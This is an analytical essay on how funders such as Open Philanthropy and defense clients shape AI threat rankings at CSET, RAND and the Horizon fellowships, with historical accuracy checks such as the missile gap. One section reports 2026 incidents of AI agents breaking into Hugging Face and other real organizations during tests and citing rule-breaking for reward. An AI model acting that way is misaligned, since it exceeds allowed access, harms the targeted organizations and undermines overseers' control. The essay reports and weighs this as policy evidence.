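In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, staff thought that security and foreign-policy officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which doesn't prevent accidents. They also worried about arms-race dynamics and about first strikes by countries that fear losing their weapons if they wait. They wrote that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse, so officials needed better advice.

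The foundation took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The foundation had paid for outreach about the report. This is another case of a contractor-funded think tank publishing an argument against the competition framing.

The foundation also chose people largely from the security world to give the advice. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization. William Hannas had been a China science and technology analyst at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner came from the foundation itself, after studying Chinese AI in Beijing. One of CSET's stated goals was to assess technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities".

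This combination fits translation best. The foundation wanted officials to worry about accidents and races, and it hired messengers they would trust, whose expertise included China. Nothing in its stated reasons suggests that it wanted the United States to win a contest, which counts against convergence, at least in 2019. But the foundation wrote those reasons for publication, and CSET's staff reviewed them first, so they may leave out motives that either organization preferred not to make public.

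The foundation had warned that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in 2021, and Dewey Murdick, who had also worked at IARPA, later became director. The foundation still gave CSET $38.92 million in August 2021, after giving $8 million in January, bringing its total to $101.92 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the August grant as $42 million.

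Murdick told The Hoya that the money gave CSET "more freedom to explore" and find the problems most relevant to Washington. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from its staff's ideas. Security officials can therefore influence what CSET studies without paying for it. If they mostly ask about China, CSET will write a lot about China, and a researcher who sorted its reports by funder would attribute the choice of topic to a foundation.

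Defense money can explain little of CSET's work directly. Open Philanthropy is the only donor CSET lists at $10 million or more. CSET lists the defense contractor Leidos and Scale AI, which has Pentagon contracts, as each giving between $15,000 and $199,999. Even if both gave the maximum, their combined total would be less than 0.5 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave.

Other foundations have also supported CSET's work on competition. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Georgetown University* lists a three-year, $3 million grant in March 2022 for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity. The program studies how AI systems used in cybersecurity can fail, which a funder acting as a counterweight to national-security funding would support, but it also studies "geostrategic competition" over AI and cyber operations.

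### RAND

RAND is a harder case because defense and intelligence clients supplied about 39 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2025. Matheny became its president in 2022, and the foundation's gifts began the following April. Open Philanthropy said that his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it, and it let him decide how to spend the first gift. The main gifts since then are:

| Date | Amount | Use |
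| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China studies center and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Fellowships and research |
| 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| 2025 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
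| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These gifts total $42 million, less than a quarter of what defense and intelligence clients paid RAND in fiscal 2025 alone, but they matter more to its AI work. RAND says that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology and that the center starts much of this research itself.

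RAND's *How We're Funded* makes the counterweight argument in general terms, saying that philanthropy pays for work on questions that may be too big, complex or new for RAND's clients. The 2025 gift for testing AI systems fits this description. The China center is harder to classify because Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* places the whole October 2023 gift within the foundation's work on potential risks from advanced AI, but doesn't explain how a China center would reduce them. Good research on China could just as easily correct exaggerated fears of a race as feed them.

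Donor-funded work at RAND can use the competition framing, as a paper from its Technology and Security Policy Center shows. In *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) begin by warning that American leadership in AI is at risk. They report that China has added an average of 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2010, while the United States has added only about 1. They also compare a Chinese power line of nearly 1,300 miles, which was finished in less than three years, with a 732-mile American line that broke ground more than 15 years after it was proposed. They aim to find ways to make the United States more competitive.

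Kalra and colleagues list ten philanthropic supporters, including Open Philanthropy, its partner Good Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. They state that RAND's donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The center began the project independently, so neither a foundation nor the Pentagon appears to have commissioned it.

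This is an imperfect counterexample to the idea that the competition framing needs a defense sponsor. The paper also drew on RAND's "income from operations", which presumably includes fees from government clients. Decades of work for those clients may have taught RAND's staff which arguments officials take seriously. The no-influence statement doesn't cover that kind of influence, or the donors' decision to support this center. The working paper also wasn't peer reviewed, and a single paper can't show how often the center uses the framing.

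Another RAND document suggests convergence. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In this strategy, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies, and countries that refused would face a superior military. It is unclear who paid for the draft, so it can't be counted as the foundation's view.

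The foundation has also funded counterweight work at CNAS. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records a September 2021 grant of $101,187 for a working group on reducing the risks of military AI. The 18-month grant averaged about $67,000 a year, roughly 5 percent of contractors' average annual giving to CNAS.

### The Horizon fellowships

Foundations also pay for people to work in government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship that placed 15 people in jobs related to AI or biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, research centers and advocacy groups, including CSET, CSIS and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties. The other five went to Congress and federal agencies, and one of them worked for the under secretary of defense for policy.

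The Horizon Institute for Public Service then took over the fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that a Horizon co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors. According to the directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, which would rule out defense contractors paying the fellows through it.

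Horizon could change how government offices rank risks through the staff it places in them, even if nobody already there changes their mind. A congressional office that has never had an AI specialist gets one at no cost, and the specialist probably learned about AI among people who take catastrophic risks seriously. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* says that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge has reason to present the program favorably because it wants donors to support Horizon, but the claim is easy to check.

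If the fellowships act as a counterweight, offices with fellows should ask more questions about misalignment than similar offices without them. If fellows translate concerns about misalignment into security terms, those offices should ask about it mainly as a matter of national security. No published study seems to have made the comparison. Such a study would need to account for offices interested in AI risk being more likely to want a fellow.

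### Eric Schmidt's philanthropy

Eric Schmidt's philanthropy is a clearer case of convergence. It and Open Philanthropy started from nearly opposite views of the problem. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt helped to fund, warned that the United States was close to losing to China, whereas Open Philanthropy had warned officials against focusing too much on technological superiority.

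Their networks still overlapped. While running CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, Matheny served on the congressional AI commission that Schmidt chaired. Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropies, appears on CSET's donor list in the same band as Leidos. The commission favored export controls, and several people from CSET later worked on them in the White House. Support for the controls doesn't show which diagnosis a person accepts, because someone who wants America to win and someone who fears a reckless race can both want China to have fewer chips. A person's views on policies where the two diagnoses conflict, such as slowing American development to allow more safety testing, would reveal more.

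### From Georgetown to the chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to several people, including Matheny, who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before his career in intelligence, and he worked in the White House between CSET and RAND. Ben Buchanan, a founding faculty fellow at CSET, and Tarun Chhabra also took White House posts on technology.

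These moves show that people from an institute that relied on one foundation helped make an important policy on China, but not that the foundation wanted the policy or that the officials would have chosen differently without its money. Matheny had already held senior intelligence posts, and Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. A new administration looking for experts on technology and security might have hired both of them even if CSET had never existed.

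Officials could also have taken the idea for the controls from the 2021 report of Schmidt's government-funded commission. Matheny was also a commissioner, so we can't tell from his case how much influence came from the commission and how much from CSET.

Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief in convergence's central assumption, that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain an irreversible advantage. The reasoning is that AGI is near and its abilities will grow suddenly once it arrives, so whoever has it first will stay ahead. If that is true, delaying China by even a few years could decide the outcome. But Transformer also says that these ideas became popular in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. They therefore explain the administration's later policy better than the original decision.

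The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticizes the network but also concedes that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET while they were in government don't mean that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions.

Government records could settle more of this. If early drafts of the controls copied technical thresholds from CSET papers, that would be good evidence that CSET's research shaped them. If officials with no connection to CSET had proposed the same thresholds earlier, the foundation's contribution would look much smaller. To learn what the donors wanted, researchers would still need the foundation's letters to CSET or the grant agreements.

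### Two opposite complaints

The best-known criticism of this network is that it made officials worry too much about extinction. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The article described a network trying to put an "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other concerns and help leading AI companies. Fortune (2023) repeated critics' fear that focusing on long-term risks would divert attention. AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that AI licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

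Republicans later made a related complaint about RAND. A Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny said that RAND "apparently had an outsized role in drafting" President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, especially its section on safety and security. The letter objected that the order would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Senator Ted Cruz, who wants America to beat China in AI, separately wrote to federal agencies objecting to their use of a law that lets them borrow staff from outside organizations. He said the borrowed AI fellows might be serving their funders.

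Transformer makes nearly the opposite complaint. It names CSET, RAND and Schmidt's project among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race toward AGI. It also notes that Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million and that the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. The criticism is more credible because it risks offending that funder, although the article still shares Coefficient Giving's view that misuse and loss of control are serious dangers.

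Both complaints can be true. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions might want to monitor American developers and keep chips from Chinese ones, since either policy reduces the number of companies building dangerous systems unsupervised. Biden's executive order introduced reporting requirements at home, and his export controls limited China's access to chips. The same advisers could have supported both without wanting to win a race. But officials who defend export controls as a way to beat China spread the competition framing whatever the original advisers intended, as the translation account predicts.

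The funders and recipients have mostly answered the first complaint. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation was separate from Horizon, and that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation before they could create their own organization. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine that summarized Politico's report, he also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. This answer fits the later fellowships better than the 2022 one, which carried the foundation's name, because the foundation recommended grants to individual fellows that year.

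When asked about the executive order, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). According to the Senate letter, a spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. CSET says that it provides analysis and doesn't advocate for policies. None of these replies addresses the charge of feeding rivalry with China. The foundation's best answer to that charge is still its 2019 warning about technological superiority, published three years before the controls.

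### When a foundation leaves

A foundation's departure can increase the influence of defense funders even if they don't spend any more. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear policy research after a final round of grants. Suppose that a field receives $50 million a year from governments and contractors and $30 million from foundations. The governments and contractors supply 62.5 percent of the total. If a foundation that gives $15 million leaves, their share rises to 77 percent:

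50 / (50 + 15) = 0.77

These amounts are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Analysts who lose foundation grants must find other sponsors or leave, and those who stay have fewer other funders to turn to if they offend a government or a weapons maker. MacArthur was still winding down its support when Egeland and Pelopidas published their study of nuclear think tanks in 2022, so its exit can't have caused the dependence they found, though it could have deepened it. Repeating the interviews now would show whether self-censorship has become more common.

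Coefficient Giving's exit from AI policy would affect its two largest security grantees differently. At RAND, government clients would carry more relative weight, as in the nuclear case. At CSET, the next largest donors are private individuals and foundations, including Google's charitable arm and the Musk Foundation. The technology industry could therefore gain influence at CSET, while the Pentagon's funding would bring it little influence unless it became a major sponsor.

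### Grants since 2025

In its *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected its funding in this area to keep growing that year. The call covered technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and threat analysis. None of these headings mentions American leadership, and under international governance the foundation sought ways to improve cooperation among "key state actors". On paper, the call is a counterweight to the Pentagon's 2026 strategy of winning through speed.

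The foundation's recent gifts to RAND follow the same pattern. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, the $10 million gift of September 2025 supports Canary, a project that develops better tests for AI systems and shares the findings with policymakers. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists about $1 million in unrestricted funding from Jaan Tallinn in 2025. The foundation also supports groups outside the security establishment, with $2.5 million for GovAI, which studies AI governance, and $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum, according to Open Philanthropy.

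The foundation may also be taking more control over the questions it funds. It closed the open call partly to give its staff more time to find gaps themselves. Applicants could disagree with the staff, but the foundation told them that being familiar with its general perspective would probably improve their chances. Experts who want this money therefore have a reason to emphasize catastrophe. Pentagon funding creates a similar incentive to emphasize speed.

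Coefficient Giving's money does less to offset the neglect of domestic harms. The 2026 call excluded projects unlikely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risks, so a study of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition would probably not have qualified. Even at an institution where foundation money had replaced all the defense money, an expert who ranks such harms highest would have to look elsewhere for support.

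## Accuracy checks: are the threat rankings right?

Pentagon money may push experts to emphasize rivals, and Coefficient Giving's money may push them to emphasize catastrophe, but either influence could make their threat rankings more accurate. Nobody can detect bias from a ranking alone. An analyst at a contractor-funded think tank might correctly warn that China is about to field a new weapon, while a professor with no outside funding wrongly dismisses the warning.

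Comparing a ranking with later events doesn't show whether money influenced it, because experts can be right or wrong whether or not they are biased. But it does show how much harm any influence could have done. The public lost little if funding led experts to warn about a real threat, but if the threat was imaginary, the public may have paid for weapons it didn't need while other dangers were neglected.

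### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 are a good test because the missiles could eventually be counted. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study, the Gaither report. The panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, also chaired RAND's board. The report warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack American bomber bases with intercontinental missiles. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960, and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

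American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and later evidence suggests that even this was too high. The 1958 forecast for 1961 was therefore at least 20 times too large. The United States already had dozens of its own missiles by then.

The pattern of errors partly supports the critics of defense funding. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, tended to give lower, more accurate ones. But the CIA had no missile force to pay for, and its estimates were also far too high. Analysts with no stake in the defense budget could easily have overestimated the threat, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and the Soviet leader,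 Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

The agencies had also estimated what the Soviets could build, and many readers took this as a forecast of what they would build. Soviet leaders deployed only a few of their clumsy first-generation missiles and waited for better ones.

The harm from the error is harder to measure. The false estimate helped create support for a missile buildup, but the Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after its defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap.

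### When analysts underestimated a rival

In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. American forecasts in the 1960s also tended to underestimate how many long-range missiles the Soviets would deploy, perhaps because the missile gap had made analysts wary of high numbers.

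Security agencies had reasons to overstate the Soviet threat in 1949 too, yet they underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb, so an interest in alarming estimates doesn't always produce them. People who remember only that error will believe too many warnings, just as remembering only the missile gap, which was overestimated, will lead people to discount too many.

The record on Chinese AI is also mixed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated China's progress. Yet DeepSeek's success in early 2025 surprised much of the American technology industry.

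### How capable is China?

In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies released their annual threat assessment. Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented it to the Senate and called China "the most capable competitor" in AI (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). This ranks China first among America's rivals, but it doesn't mean that China is ahead of the United States, and it doesn't say how large the gap is. She was more precise about missiles, forecasting that the number threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. People can check that forecast in 2035, but her statement has no comparable figure for AI.

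According to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, the assessment also warned that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by that year and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. RAND expects China's AI development to remain at least a close second to America's, although export controls force Chinese companies to ration their computing power.

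China also ranks second on measurements of the models themselves. The Cipher Brief reports estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, a gap that DeepSeek acknowledged, and says the research group Epoch AI puts the lag closer to seven months. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Chinese developers had seven of the top 28 language models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

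Experts are therefore right to take Chinese AI seriously, but there is little public evidence that China already leads in the most advanced models. In 2021 the congressional AI commission warned that China would probably take the lead within a decade if the United States didn't act. That warning is harder to judge because the decade isn't over and the United States has acted, so the commissioners could claim to have been right whoever leads in 2031.

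The real gap could also be smaller or larger than public tests suggest, because China has models it hasn't released, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief. The same article argues that a lead of a few months means little to armed forces that need years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official who works for a cybersecurity company, said that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster.

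This is the best argument for ranking Chinese capability high even if American models stay ahead. But it weakens the case for a race to build better models, because if a three-month lead has no military value, finishing the next model three months sooner won't add much security. The argument is also hard to check, since no public index measures how well the Chinese military uses AI.

### What does China intend?

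In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that American companies were racing one another and using China as the justification. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made it a national target. The government was promoting the use of AI throughout the economy and showed no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It had also begun work on an AI law and supported a new association for AI safety. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

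His argument faced a test in March 2026, when China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners promise to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium thinks the word "exploring" suggests that Beijing isn't yet convinced that current methods are the only route to AGI.

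The translation may also be wrong. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the same Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may be closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI". If so, the planners may only want systems that can do many kinds of work.

The rest of the plan mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the government's priorities. The six parts of its "AI+" program are science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, many of the passages on AI repeat the government's AI+ document of August 2025 almost word for word. The planners also call for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warnings and respond to emergencies. RAND, which has large defense contracts, reached a similar view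 to Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race story. It found in 2025 that officials in Beijing talked less about AGI than about economic and industrial uses.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China doesn't have to be racing to superintelligence to be dangerous. Janes, a defense publisher, says the new plan prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. A military that combines ordinary AI models with large numbers of drones could threaten Taiwan without AGI. Chinese companies may also have bigger ambitions than their government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective.

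Intentions can also change faster than infrastructure. The plan orders feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and according to Trivium it calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology, including chips. If the government builds such clusters for industry, it could later use them to pursue AGI.

This reply is a strong argument for watching China, but it doesn't show that China is racing to superintelligence now. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will remain rivals in AI, but they object to Americans treating a race to superintelligence as a fact. On the public evidence, they are probably right about the Chinese government and less clearly right about Chinese companies.

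Intelligence agencies could get better evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that they could track the electricity that Chinese data centers use and the effects of chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organizations and researchers. A secret project large enough to overtake the leading American companies would probably show up in those records, as missile launchers did in satellite photographs. American policy is also hard to reconcile with a belief in an all-out race. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out.

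### The agents that left their tests

Critics say that security experts neglect misalignment, and new evidence about it emerged in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, both published investigations of the attack in August.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Hugging Face investigations and a 2026 incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

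Anyone who thought in 2025 that advanced AI systems would rarely cross the boundaries their developers set should now consider such crossings more likely. Their estimate of the chance that people will permanently lose control of these systems should rise by less, because the agents in the Hugging Face case had been given hacking tasks, human error contributed to Anthropic's incidents, and the companies were able to stop the tests. An agent that resisted being stopped, or copied itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach, would be much stronger evidence of that risk.

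The incidents alone don't justify ranking loss of control above hostile use of AI, which has also caused real harm. Gabbard told the Senate that in August 2025 criminals or other "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort governments, health-care and emergency services, and religious institutions. She also said, four months before the Hugging Face attack, that it would be critical for humans to stay in control of machines that might act against Americans' interests. At least one head of a national-security funder had therefore mentioned the danger in public before the attack.

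### A harm at home that researchers could measure

Some domestic harms are easier to measure than either of these dangers. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and treated high cost as a sign of poor health. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

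Obermeyer and his colleagues could measure the error because they had records of the patients' actual health. No such record exists for a future war or an AI system that escapes control. The hospital case is therefore more certain, but it would be a mistake to rank it first just because the data are good, or last because nobody died in a single dramatic event.

### Different rankings without bias

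Experts can agree on all this evidence and still rank the risks differently. Some rank by probability, while others also consider severity. A common way to combine the two is:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of killing 1,000 people and an escaped AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing 1 million. The cyberattack is 50 times as likely, but its expected harm is 500 deaths, compared with 10,000 for the escaped system. One expert could rank the cyberattack first because it is more likely, and another could rank the escaped system first because its expected harm is greater, and neither would have made a mistake. If the chance of the AI disaster were 0.01 percent, its expected harm would fall to 100 deaths, and the cyberattack would rank first on both measures. Nobody can measure such a small probability accurately, so honest experts can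 easily disagree about it by a factor of 100.

Disagreement about a single assumption can also change the whole ranking. Amadori and colleagues describe people who expect superintelligence soon and think its operators will be able to control it. For them, the greatest danger is that a rival builds it first. Others also expect superintelligence soon but think nobody will be able to control it, so they fear the technology itself, whichever country builds it. A third group expects AI to change society less radically and worries more about job losses, concentrated power and manipulation. Funding could still influence which assumption an expert accepts, but different rankings don't prove that it did.

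Threat rankings also differ because sponsors have different remits. The Pentagon can defend a network against Chinese hackers, but it isn't responsible for how civilian hospitals select patients. A report it commissions on military threats will leave out the hospitals, even if its authors think they matter more. This is reasonable as long as readers know what the report covers, but it becomes misleading when a senator treats a ranking of military threats as a ranking of everything that could go wrong with AI.

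The intelligence agencies' own assessment has such limits. Gabbard said it follows the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, which is why she discussed migration and drug cartels long before AI. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment skips disinformation, which came second among AI threats in the IST survey of security practitioners. Other critics wanted a harder line on adversaries. The National Interest (2026) complained that the agencies hedged on current cyber operations and on the most likely crisis over Taiwan. The assessment is useful evidence about China, but the order of its topics isn't a neutral standard for judging how experts rank risks.

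### Finding a benchmark

The missile gap ended when satellites let analysts count launchers. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes, AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Researchers could instead ask experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as whether a Chinese model will lead a named index by the end of 2027, or whether a company will report that an agent copied itself to an outside server.

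After the deadlines, a simple measure of threat inflation would be:

inflation = average forecast − share of events that happened

Suppose that funded experts gave 100 possible Chinese advances an average probability of 60 percent, unfunded experts gave the same advances 45 percent, and 40 of the 100 happened. The funded experts would have overestimated the average probability by 20 percentage points and the unfunded ones by 5. Selection could still explain the 15-point difference, but the more alarmed group would also have been less accurate. If 60 of the advances had happened instead, the funded experts' average would have been exactly right.

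The method works best for events that happen often. A catastrophe that kills millions may never happen, and its absence by 2030 wouldn't show that a 5 percent forecast was wrong. A warning can also prevent the event it describes, as when a company fixes a weakness before an agent exploits it. Researchers can partly address these problems by asking about smaller events that would make a catastrophe more likely, but experts may disagree about which events those are.

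An expert's good forecasts about China wouldn't be enough to justify ranking China as the top threat. To test her ranking, researchers would have to score her forecasts about both China and misalignment, and ask how much harm she expects from each.
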